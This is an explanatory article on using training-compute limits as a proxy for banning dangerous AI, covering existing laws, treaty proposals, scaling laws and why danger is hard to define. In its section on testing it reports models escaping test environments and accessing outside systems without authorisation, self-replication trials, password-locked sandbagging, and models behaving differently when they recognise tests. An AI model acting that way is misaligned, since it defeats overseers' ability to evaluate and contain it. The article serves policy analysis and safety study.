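# Limiting large AI training runs as a stand-in for banning dangerous AI

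## Background: training runs, proxies and the two kinds of limit

A training-compute limit is a threshold for how much computation a developer uses to train an AI model. Under several existing laws, developers who exceed the threshold must publish safety documents or report to the state. Some researchers want governments to go further and agree on a limit that nobody may exceed. They fear that a sufficiently advanced AI system could cause a catastrophe, possibly including human extinction. There is no agreed test for identifying dangerous projects before the systems exist, but inspectors can measure computation. Most of the arguments about these limits concern how well the amount of computation indicates danger, and how long it will continue to do so.

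### How developers make a model

The models at issue are very large collections of numbers, called weights or parameters. The weights determine how a model turns an input (a question, a photograph, a page of code) into an output. They start out arbitrary, so the output is noise. Training adjusts them until the output is useful.

Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. The developer feeds it a huge amount of text, often with images and other data, and trains it to predict what comes next. A program measures the error in each prediction, called the loss, and adjusts the model's weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Over trillions of words, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of these help predict the next word.

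Post-training then shapes the pretrained model into something people can use. Developers fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to high scores. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, describes post-training as far less compute-intensive than pretraining. That description fits the models of 2023 and 2024 better than later ones, because developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning.

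Running a trained model to get answers from it is called inference. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but a popular model may serve hundreds of millions of users. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the total compute used for inference over such a model's life can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude. A limit on training runs does not restrict inference, so anyone who already has a model can keep running it.

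### What a FLOP is, and how many a model takes

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, which means operations *per second* and measures how fast a chip works, as a speedometer measures how fast a car is moving. Training compute is the total for the whole run, like the distance a car has covered by the end of a trip, so a developer can reach the same total with many chips in a week or with few chips in a year.

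A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight per token (a word or piece of a word). For example, a model with 100 billion (10^11) weights trained on 10 trillion (10^13) tokens needs about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, calculates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need 730 days to perform 10^24 operations. That works out at about 10^15 operations per chip per second, roughly an H100's maximum speed in the number format most training uses. At that rate, 1,000 chips would finish in under twelve days, and 100,000 chips would reach 10^26 operations in the same time. Real runs take longer because chips spend a good part of their time waiting for data and for each other. MIRI estimates that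 a 10^24-operation run costs around a million dollars.

The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, or about tenfold every year and a half, according to research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Shen and Lim plot the frontier models of 2020 to 2025 in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, on an axis that runs from 10^22 to 10^27. Their data come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute from outside because the developers of the leading closed models mostly don't disclose it.

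| Training compute (FLOP) | Model or legal line |
|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 | GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) |
| 4 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek, 2025) |
| 5 × 10^24 | gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI, 2025) |
| 10^25 | Line in the EU's AI Act |
| 2 × 10^25 | GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) |
| 10^26 | Line in the California and New York laws |
| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) |

The GPT-3 figure comes from OpenAI, the GPT-4 and Grok 4 figures are Epoch AI estimates, and the other two come from MIRI. Those two models, at 4 and 5 × 10^24, are newer than GPT-4 and used a fraction of its compute, yet MIRI still classes them as near the frontier.

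### Target and proxy

Legislators want traffic law to prevent dangerous driving, but two honest witnesses may disagree about whether a driver was dangerous. So legislators also set a speed limit. Speed is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a rule restricts because its target (here, dangerous driving) is too hard to measure directly. Drivers know in advance how fast they may go, and police can settle most disputes with a radar gun.

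Every proxy forbids some harmless acts and permits some harmful ones. A sober driver who does ten over the limit on an empty motorway at dawn breaks the law but endangers hardly anyone, while a driver who texts past a school at five under complies with the speed limit. Lowering the limit stops more of the dangerous drivers but also fines more of the harmless ones, and raising it does the opposite. To reduce both errors at once, legislators would need a different proxy that follows the target more closely.

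California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, contains both a target and a proxy. The target is "catastrophic risk", which the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

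This definition of the target is fairly precise, but it is useless for deciding whether a developer's next training run falls under the law. So the legislature wrote a second definition, of a "frontier model", which is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A model might pass that threshold and still be no help to a bioweapons programme and never escape anyone's control. The threshold could also miss dangerous models. The legislature warned in the act's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that California may then need another law.

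On the roads, the second error is tolerable partly because a court can still convict the texting driver afterwards under the direct rule against dangerous driving. People who want a hard limit on AI training doubt that there will always be a chance to respond afterwards. MIRI argues that a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, and that a dangerous model may by then be impossible to contain.

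### Ceilings and triggers

A rule can use a number as a ceiling or as a trigger. A bridge's weight limit is a ceiling, because heavier lorries may not cross. Lorry licensing uses weight as a trigger, because drivers may take a lorry above a certain weight on the road only if they have an extra licence. In AI policy, a compute ceiling forbids training runs that use more than a set amount of compute, while a compute trigger keeps those runs legal but requires developers to take steps such as testing the model or reporting to a regulator.

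Mistaking a harmless run for a dangerous one does more harm under a ceiling than under a trigger. Under a trigger, the developer loses some time and money on tests and paperwork, the tests find nothing, and the model goes on sale. The compute threshold is only a crude first filter, and a better one follows it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends this use of compute, as a filter that leads to further scrutiny "rather than an end in and of itself", with a way of updating the number. A ceiling has no second filter, so the harmless model is never built and any good it would have done is lost. An argument that compute is accurate enough for a trigger therefore doesn't establish that it is accurate enough for a ceiling.

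However, a developer can comply with a trigger by filing every report and still train a catastrophically dangerous model, unless another rule allows a regulator to step in. That may be acceptable if the main concern is embarrassing or costly failures. People who fear that a single run could end in human extinction tend to propose ceilings instead, because a reporting duty seems inadequate for that risk. MIRI's proposed treaty would set a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the Californian figure.

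### The laws that already use training compute

So far governments have used training compute only as a trigger for regulatory requirements. President Biden was the first to do so, in Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, which required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

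The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024 with a lower threshold, 10^25. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model above it carries "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's separate duties for "high-risk" AI systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. That category depends on what a system is for, not how much compute went into it.

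California's legislature passed an earlier bill with a compute threshold, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026, the starting date given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a short report on each new model it releases. It must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of their findings on the risks of using their own models internally. The act does not limit the size of model anyone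 may train. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the definition of a frontier model, which includes the compute threshold.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on December 19, 2025 and a negotiated rewrite on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) repeats California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word, including the 10^26 threshold, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days. The act will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the official text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Companies can already prepare for it through a registration portal that the state opened in November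 2026. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the fines as up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Other legislators are copying the Californian and New York laws. Illinois's governor signed a bill in July 2026 that follows them (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*) and takes effect in 2027. In Congress, a proposed bill would write the 10^26 definition into federal law (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act*).

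### The problem as Scher and Thiergart put it

None of these laws is meant to stop dangerous AI from being created. A treaty with that aim would have to define what it forbids, which Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart found difficult in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report dated November 2024 and posted to a public preprint server in June 2025. They suggest reading it as an answer to how the United States and China would each verify that the other was keeping an agreement about AI development. Inspectors would need a forbidden activity to look for. Dangerous AI development was the obvious candidate, but "it is unclear how to classify future AI development as dangerous or safe" (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Large training runs currently appear to be a proxy for danger, so they studied how to verify that nobody is conducting one.

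Scher and Thiergart call the proxy "rough" and say the size of a pretraining run is only "sometimes" a guide to risk. They focus on pretraining but warn that a future agreement may also have to cover post-training or inference. They do not recommend a compute ceiling as the best policy. They chose their goals because earlier work had discussed them and verification methods fit them, and they say other goals might reduce more risk. An agreement might require every frontier developer to follow a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. It might instead prohibit dangerous development and deployment at every stage, or halt all frontier development until the science of AI safety is much more mature. Scher and Thiergart consider international approval of safety cases closer to the ideal than a limit on the number of training operations.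 They use the limit because they think the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough to apply the better rule.

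## Why "dangerous AI" cannot yet be written into a rule

A government that wanted to ban dangerous AI directly would have to define it. People have tried to define it by a catastrophic outcome, by superintelligence, by a list of forbidden capabilities, and by certain kinds of research or design. To hold between rival states, a ban's wording must meet three requirements. Inspectors must be able to apply it before the system exists. Two governments that distrust each other must be able to agree on whether someone broke it. And developers must be able to tell in advance whether a planned project is legal, because otherwise honest companies will break the rule by accident and dishonest ones will claim that their deliberate violations were accidents.

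### Banning the outcome

The most direct rule would forbid building AI that causes human extinction or escapes human control. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (2025), a lawyer who works on AI safety argues against defining a ban by such outcomes. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can.) The lawyer argues that nobody would break a ban on AI that causes extinction until extinction had happened, when no court would be left to enforce it.

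Draft bans tend to cover AI that *could* lead to extinction, so a court could apply them before any harm occurred. But the judges would have to decide whether a system that nobody has built yet could kill everyone, and AI researchers disagree widely about that. One side's experts would put the chance near zero, the other's would put it above half, and neither side could produce a measurement. California's definition of catastrophic risk has the same weakness, despite its precise figures for deaths and damage.

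The lawyer would rather attach liability to something that comes earlier than the harm, as regulators do in other fields. Under the EU's data protection law, regulators can fine a company for poor security even if nobody has broken in. Under American export-control law, supplying restricted software without a licence is an offence whatever the supplier intended. (The post also cites European product liability, which fits less well, because a claimant there must already have suffered damage.)

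Some supporters of a ban think people worry too much about definitions, because criminal courts handle vague concepts every day. Murder, for example, depends on the killer's intention, which nobody can observe. One lawyer answers that society survives when a court mistakes murder for manslaughter, and that the threat of prison keeps most people from coming close to breaking the law. An AI ban would more likely resemble product-safety law, enforced with fines. Companies would then treat it as multinationals treat tax law, obeying the text while doing perhaps 80 percent of what legislators wanted to stop.

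A reader in Tokyo offered a good counterexample under the Substack copy of *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*. By this reader's account, Japan's tax authority keeps its rules deliberately vague and punishes companies that violate the spirit of a rule, even if they follow its text. It publishes answers to companies' questions, but it won't honour an answer if somebody exploits a loophole in bad faith. An AI regulator with that much authority might work well within one country, but I can't see who would hold that authority across countries.

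 Neither Washington nor Beijing would let the other decide what the spirit of a treaty required.

### Banning superintelligence by name

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology, published a very short Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a ban on building superintelligence that would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The institute describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, and people who agree on little else, such as Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and political strategist Steve Bannon.

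Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, objected that the statement was too vague to turn into policy. He also doubted that scientists could agree superintelligence was safe before anyone had built it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology that its developers say might cause extinction. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, often compares AI with medicine, where a company has to show that a drug is safe before selling it and the regulator doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous.

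Shifting the burden of proof solves part of the problem, but somebody still has to decide which projects need the proof. That is fairly easy in medicine, where any new substance sold to treat a disease has to go through the regulator. A rule that made every AI project prove its safety would cover even spam filters. Limiting the rule to projects that might produce superintelligence would require officials to recognise such projects in advance, which they cannot yet do.

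The institute's description applies to a finished system, and a developer planning one can't tell whether it will match. A company can honestly say that it is building a better programmer or research assistant, and the training may look much the same as for a system that fits the description. Two governments could also argue for years about whether a finished system meets the "essentially all" standard. Models are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so a state that wanted to keep its system could look for tasks that people still do better.

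The term "super intelligence" has also become less useful in the United States. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that on September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Under that usage, a ban on super intelligence would cover every chatbot.

### Drawing red lines around capabilities

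In this debate, a red line is something that no AI system may do or be able to do. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 proposed several. One was that no system should be "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", and others concerned cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asking governments to agree on a set of red lines by the end of 2026.

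The EU already bans some AI practices, such as social scoring and inferring employees' emotions at work. The ban applies to selling and using such systems, so a company may still build one in-house. That is reasonable for social scoring, which hurts nobody until someone uses it, but it would be the wrong design for a system that might escape from its developer's servers.

Supporters of red lines have a strong reply to the charge that danger is too vague to define. They argue that a rule could cover the handful of abilities that appear in most stories of AI catastrophe, without a complete theory of what could go wrong. The lawyer points to nuclear arms control, where negotiators settled on figures rather than trying to define a civilisation-ending weapon. These figures included zero yield for nuclear tests, 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kg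 for 300 km. For AI, the lawyer suggests looking at autonomous replication, acquiring resources at scale and systematic deception, though only as illustrations.

Companies already make decisions on this basis. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter protections around Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. An American policy proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would give the federal standards institute, the national laboratories and the security and health agencies six months to publish a common scale of hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with safeguards for each level. The scale would be modeled on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels for laboratories, which work well enough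 although nobody knows which pathogen will cause the next pandemic.

The nuclear comparison supports capability red lines less than it seems to. The kilogram figures help international inspectors decide how much missing material matters, and the missile figures come from an export-control arrangement. All of these figures concern things that people can weigh or measure, but nobody can weigh systematic deception. The lawyer warns that policymakers without a good definition will use "blunt proxies (compute caps)", but a kilogram of plutonium is more like a FLOP than a capability, because plutonium and compute are both inputs.

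Another commenter on the Substack copy belongs to a group that would cap model size and compute, and would also ban training any model that its developers expect to score above 86 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The threshold is clear, but GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in March 2023, and the public then used it for two years without a catastrophe. The commenter concedes that the limits may be too strict or too lax and would rather err on the side of caution.

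### Capabilities appear only after training

Developers can forecast fairly well how accurately a planned model will predict text, but they are much worse at forecasting which abilities it will have. So under a rule that bans models with certain capabilities, a developer usually has to train and test a model before finding out whether training it was legal.

The best answer is to test unfinished versions during the run and stop if one crosses the line. That would catch some dangerous models early, but the version that crossed the line would already exist, and someone could steal it. Post-training can also add abilities that the earlier versions didn't show. Even testing the finished model may not settle whether it is dangerous. When Anthropic tightened its protections for Claude Opus 4, it said it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A foreign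 inspector with less access would find it even harder to tell.

Testing can itself go wrong. According to Mascellino, Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments. In September 2026, a group of national leaders cited capable systems "circumventing testing safeguards" in a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026).

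Two states would find it hard to agree on whether an AI model had crossed even a seemingly yes-or-no threshold such as self-replication. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two openly available models had crossed this red line by making working copies of themselves in 50 and 90 percent of trials. Four months later, the UK's AI Security Institute published its own tests, which also covered obtaining computing power and surviving attempts at removal. It concluded that the leading models could do many of the steps but did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. Both groups could be right about what they measured, and they had no particular reason to quarrel. Under a treaty, though, one government would have declared a violation and the other would have denied it.

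### How a dangerous model can pass a test

A low score may only mean that the testers didn't bring out the model's full ability. Better instructions, extra software tools or a little more training can raise its performance a great deal, and finding the right combination is called elicitation. Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers retrained the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. An inspector who only typed questions into a chat window would have learned much less. A state might also hide an ability on purpose. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. A small amount of further training usually recovered the hidden ability, but inspectors can only do that if the state gives them the model's weights.

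Test scores may also have little to do with actual harm. In the Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8 percent of questions about practical laboratory problems correctly, while expert virologists scored 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. But in a randomised trial published in February 2026, the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks that together resembled making a virus. Of those with AI models, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with just the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial does not prove that today's models are harmless, because the models it used dated from mid-2025 and the AI group did somewhat better at several individual tasks. It does make it hard to decide what test score should count as evidence that a model can help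 someone make a weapon.

Some models can also recognise when they are being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro could tell test transcripts from real use. Given one of each, it would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human baseline. Test results could be misleading if a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signals of test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more often in some of their tests. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, warned that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often and that reliable testing before release had become harder.

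Capability tests can still show that a model is able to do something dangerous, such as hack into a well-defended network. A clean result is weaker evidence, because it may mean that the model is safe, that the testing wasn't thorough enough, or that the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

### Banning a kind of research or design

A rule about how people build AI avoids some of these problems, since inspectors could in principle read the plans before training starts. ControlAI, a campaign group, took this approach in *A Narrow Path* (2024). The group wants governments to prohibit superintelligence and several precursors, including AI systems that improve other AI systems, systems that can break out of their environment, and systems whose limits developers can't establish in advance.

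Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He defines AGI as having all three, and thinks systems that lack one are much easier to control. A program that predicts protein structures is highly capable but narrow and passive, while a self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive. Developers can therefore keep building powerful tools as long as they leave out one of the three.

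Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, separates developments that governments must prohibit, mainly a runaway to superintelligence, from powerful general systems that they must manage. He accepts grey areas and nuance for managed systems and wants strong institutions to deal with them. He thinks only the prohibition needs definitions "as crisp as possible", with practical verification and enforcement. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are similarly optimistic about rules for the process of development and deployment, which they think outsiders can verify and audit.

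A ban on a research aim might also do some good even if nobody could enforce it perfectly. Researchers like to publish, and most would rather not hide their work from the police, so making the pursuit of AGI illegal in one country would probably slow it down there.

Rules that depend on purpose have a worse record between rival states. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so legality depends largely on purpose, and the treaty has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and then built an enormous secret weapons programme. An AI treaty that depended on researchers' aims would invite suspicion of similar cheating, because the same code and chips can serve a permitted project or a forbidden one.

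The proposed designs are also hard to tell apart in practice. Autonomy depends partly on the software around a model. A programmer can turn a chatbot into an agent with a fairly short program that lets it use tools and keeps prompting it for the next step. Generality comes from broad pretraining, which nearly every useful language model has. Developers already use AI to improve AI, by having models write and debug the code that trains the next ones. A strict reading of a ban on this would prohibit much ordinary programming, while a loose one would permit most of what ControlAI fears. Aguirre backs up his definition with numerical limits on computation, which he says officials can quantify and audit "with relatively little ambiguity" once they have good rules for it.

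### What governments and companies agreed in 2026

None of these definitions appeared in the main declarations of 2026. On September 21, leaders representing 21 countries and the European Commission issued the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which asks for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Mandatory testing is useful, but someone must still decide which results should stop a project.

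Eight days later President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite the title, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, note that the term refers to AI broadly. The document fits on a page, plus another for the signatures. Its operative part consists of four layers of controls and audits:

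- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

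The checks test whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Because the companies decide what is intended, an auditor could approve controls that work as planned without ever deciding whether a company's model is too dangerous to build. The signatories agreed to meet regularly and develop standards, and they acknowledged that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. For now the accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord also binds nobody in China, and Trump turned down calls that same week to work with Beijing on AI safety, according to The Star's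 *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

The Paris Call of November 9 is longer and names more of the danger. In the text on the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories list misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and risks from autonomy, misalignment and loss of control. Developers promise to install mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use. They will also support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". But the common framework for evaluating models is something the signatories have committed to establish, and they haven't set any level of risk at which a developer must use the shutdown mechanism. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported the absence of shared risk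 limits and the French safety group CeSIA's complaint that the declaration lacks teeth. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. (The Dutch list has nine states and nine companies, while Stanciuc counted six and ten.)

Two weeks later in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant agreeing on common baselines for frontier systems and "common methods to evaluate and verify risks", as quoted in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Governments have not yet agreed on these baselines or methods.

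*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported on December 2 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. Politics explains much of the vagueness of the 2026 texts, since a vague promise is easier to sign. But even a government ready to sign a precise promise would have trouble writing it.

### The missing measurement

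Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, and weapons designers generally want about 90 percent. An inspector can take a sample years before anyone assembles a bomb, and a laboratory in another country can repeat the measurement. Inspectors can learn a lot from this measurement about how close a government is to a weapon, though not what it intends.

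*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* says there is no common way to identify when an AI model becomes dangerous, and its hazard scale would still rely largely on what examiners find in models that already exist. Treaty drafters need a property that they can measure before training finishes, that rival inspectors would measure the same way, and that distinguishes dangerous systems from safe ones. Researchers can't yet tell from a planned model's data, design and size whether it will try to deceive its developers or be able to help with a weapon. But they can estimate how much computation the training run will take.

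## Why training compute is the usual choice, and how well it tracks danger

Training compute is easy to estimate in advance, but so is the amount of concrete in a data centre, and nobody proposes a treaty on concrete. A useful proxy has to pass five tests:

- It moves with the danger, so lowering the number makes a catastrophe less likely.
- People know its value before they act.
- Outsiders can check it.
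- It is hard to manipulate, meaning that nobody can easily lower the number and keep the danger.
- A limit on it catches few harmless acts.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put training compute through a similar list and conclude that it is currently the best measure for picking out models that deserve a regulator's attention. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, mostly agree but have more doubts. (Heim is an author of both.)

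### Where compute does well

Large runs need tens of thousands of chips and many millions of dollars, so developers plan them carefully. Erben and colleagues think a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the final pretraining run whether it will exceed a legal threshold.

Outsiders can check how much compute a training run used because many developers rent their chips. The cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, so it can estimate the size of the run without seeing code or data. Testing a model's abilities requires access to the model, which companies and governments are much less willing to give. The check is weaker when the developer and the cloud company are the same firm.

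Compute is also fairly hard to manipulate. A developer can train a model to fail a test while keeping the ability the test measures, but cutting compute without changing anything else produces a worse model. Better methods do allow the same ability with less compute. Heim and Koessler regard this as natural progress rather than circumvention, which is reasonable for a law that requires companies to file reports. It is less reassuring for a treaty, because a state that builds a forbidden system with a tenth of the compute has escaped the limit, whatever its intentions.

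Compute thresholds can also have cruder loopholes. President Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequences. Hooker (2024) points out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that a developer could keep the biological data below half of the total and face only the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher.

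Compute thresholds have a mixed record of sparing harmless training runs. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a 10^25 run cost about $7 million and those for a 10^26 run about $70 million, so thresholds at those levels don't affect most universities and small companies. But the same thresholds will cover more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10^26, and presumably many of them will be unremarkable by then. Some models also need more compute for reasons unrelated to danger. Hooker notes that each additional language requires more compute, so a single threshold is more restrictive for developers who want to serve speakers of many languages. She also cites the biological model xTrimoPGLM, which exceeded the order's special threshold sixfold without appearing much riskier than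 earlier models.

Most of the controversy is about whether danger rises with compute. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. They call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk because none of these correlations is perfect. To illustrate how the errors compound, suppose each correlation were 0.8 and the errors at each step were unrelated. The correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5, and differences in compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

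### Scaling laws

The relationship between compute and loss is the best understood part of the chain. Researchers train a series of small models with increasing amounts of compute and measure each one's loss on text left out of its training data. When they plot loss against compute on logarithmic axes, the points fall close to a straight line, which is called a scaling law.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, fitted the formula L = (C₀/C)^0.05, where L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. Multiplying the compute by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. So the first tenfold increase cuts the loss by 11 percent, and the next one cuts what remains by another 11 percent. (Later versions add a minimum that the loss can never go below, because no model can predict text perfectly.)

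Within its limits, predicting a larger model's loss from smaller training runs works well. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fitted a curve to small runs, then trained a model with eight times as much compute as the largest of them. The model's loss was on the curve or very slightly below it.

The same work also illustrates the main limitation, which is that each scaling law holds for one combination of methods and data. The large model had an unusual design that grew during training, from 5 billion weights to 7.4 billion. Its loss fell faster with added compute than an ordinary design's, so its advantage widened as compute increased. Switching to a better-filtered collection of web text improved the models' performance on tasks by a constant factor. A developer who changes the methods or data can reach a different loss with the same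 compute, so a limit of 10^25 FLOP doesn't correspond to any fixed level of loss.

MIRI wants a compute ceiling, but its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that scaling laws can't forecast precisely what the field will produce while methods and data are improving so fast. MIRI expects the forecasts to become more reliable if a treaty also restricts research into better methods.

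### From loss to useful abilities

A low loss is not dangerous in itself. Loss is an average over all the words in a text, so a small improvement might come from better spelling or from better chemistry. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives a well-known example of how unevenly abilities can improve. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

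Some researchers think such jumps mostly result from how tests are scored. If a test gives no credit for a nearly correct sum, a steadily improving model will score zero for a long time and then seem to learn arithmetic suddenly. That may well be right, but it doesn't help a regulator much. An attacker's code either breaks into a server or fails, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters.

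Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on how well losses in small models predict a larger model's performance on particular tasks. The results closely fitted a linear trend in only 39 percent of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setup could change the trend completely. Average performance over many tasks is easier to predict, and *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) found a law relating it to loss, but left individual tasks to future work. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with the same loss tend to have the same capabilities even if their size and design differ, provided they learned from the same pretraining data, but rival developers use different data.

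For a treaty, predicting a model's average performance is less useful than predicting specific abilities. Negotiators worry about a few abilities, such as helping with a biological weapon, and a model could be mediocre on average and still have one of them. Some abilities may be easier to forecast than others. Hooker says that code generation has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have been far more erratic.

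### What the benchmark data show

Researchers can also compare compute directly with test scores, without using loss. The largest such study cited here, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson's *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It compares each model's training compute with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, controlling for release date and developer. Ten times as much compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50 percent correct to about 69 percent.

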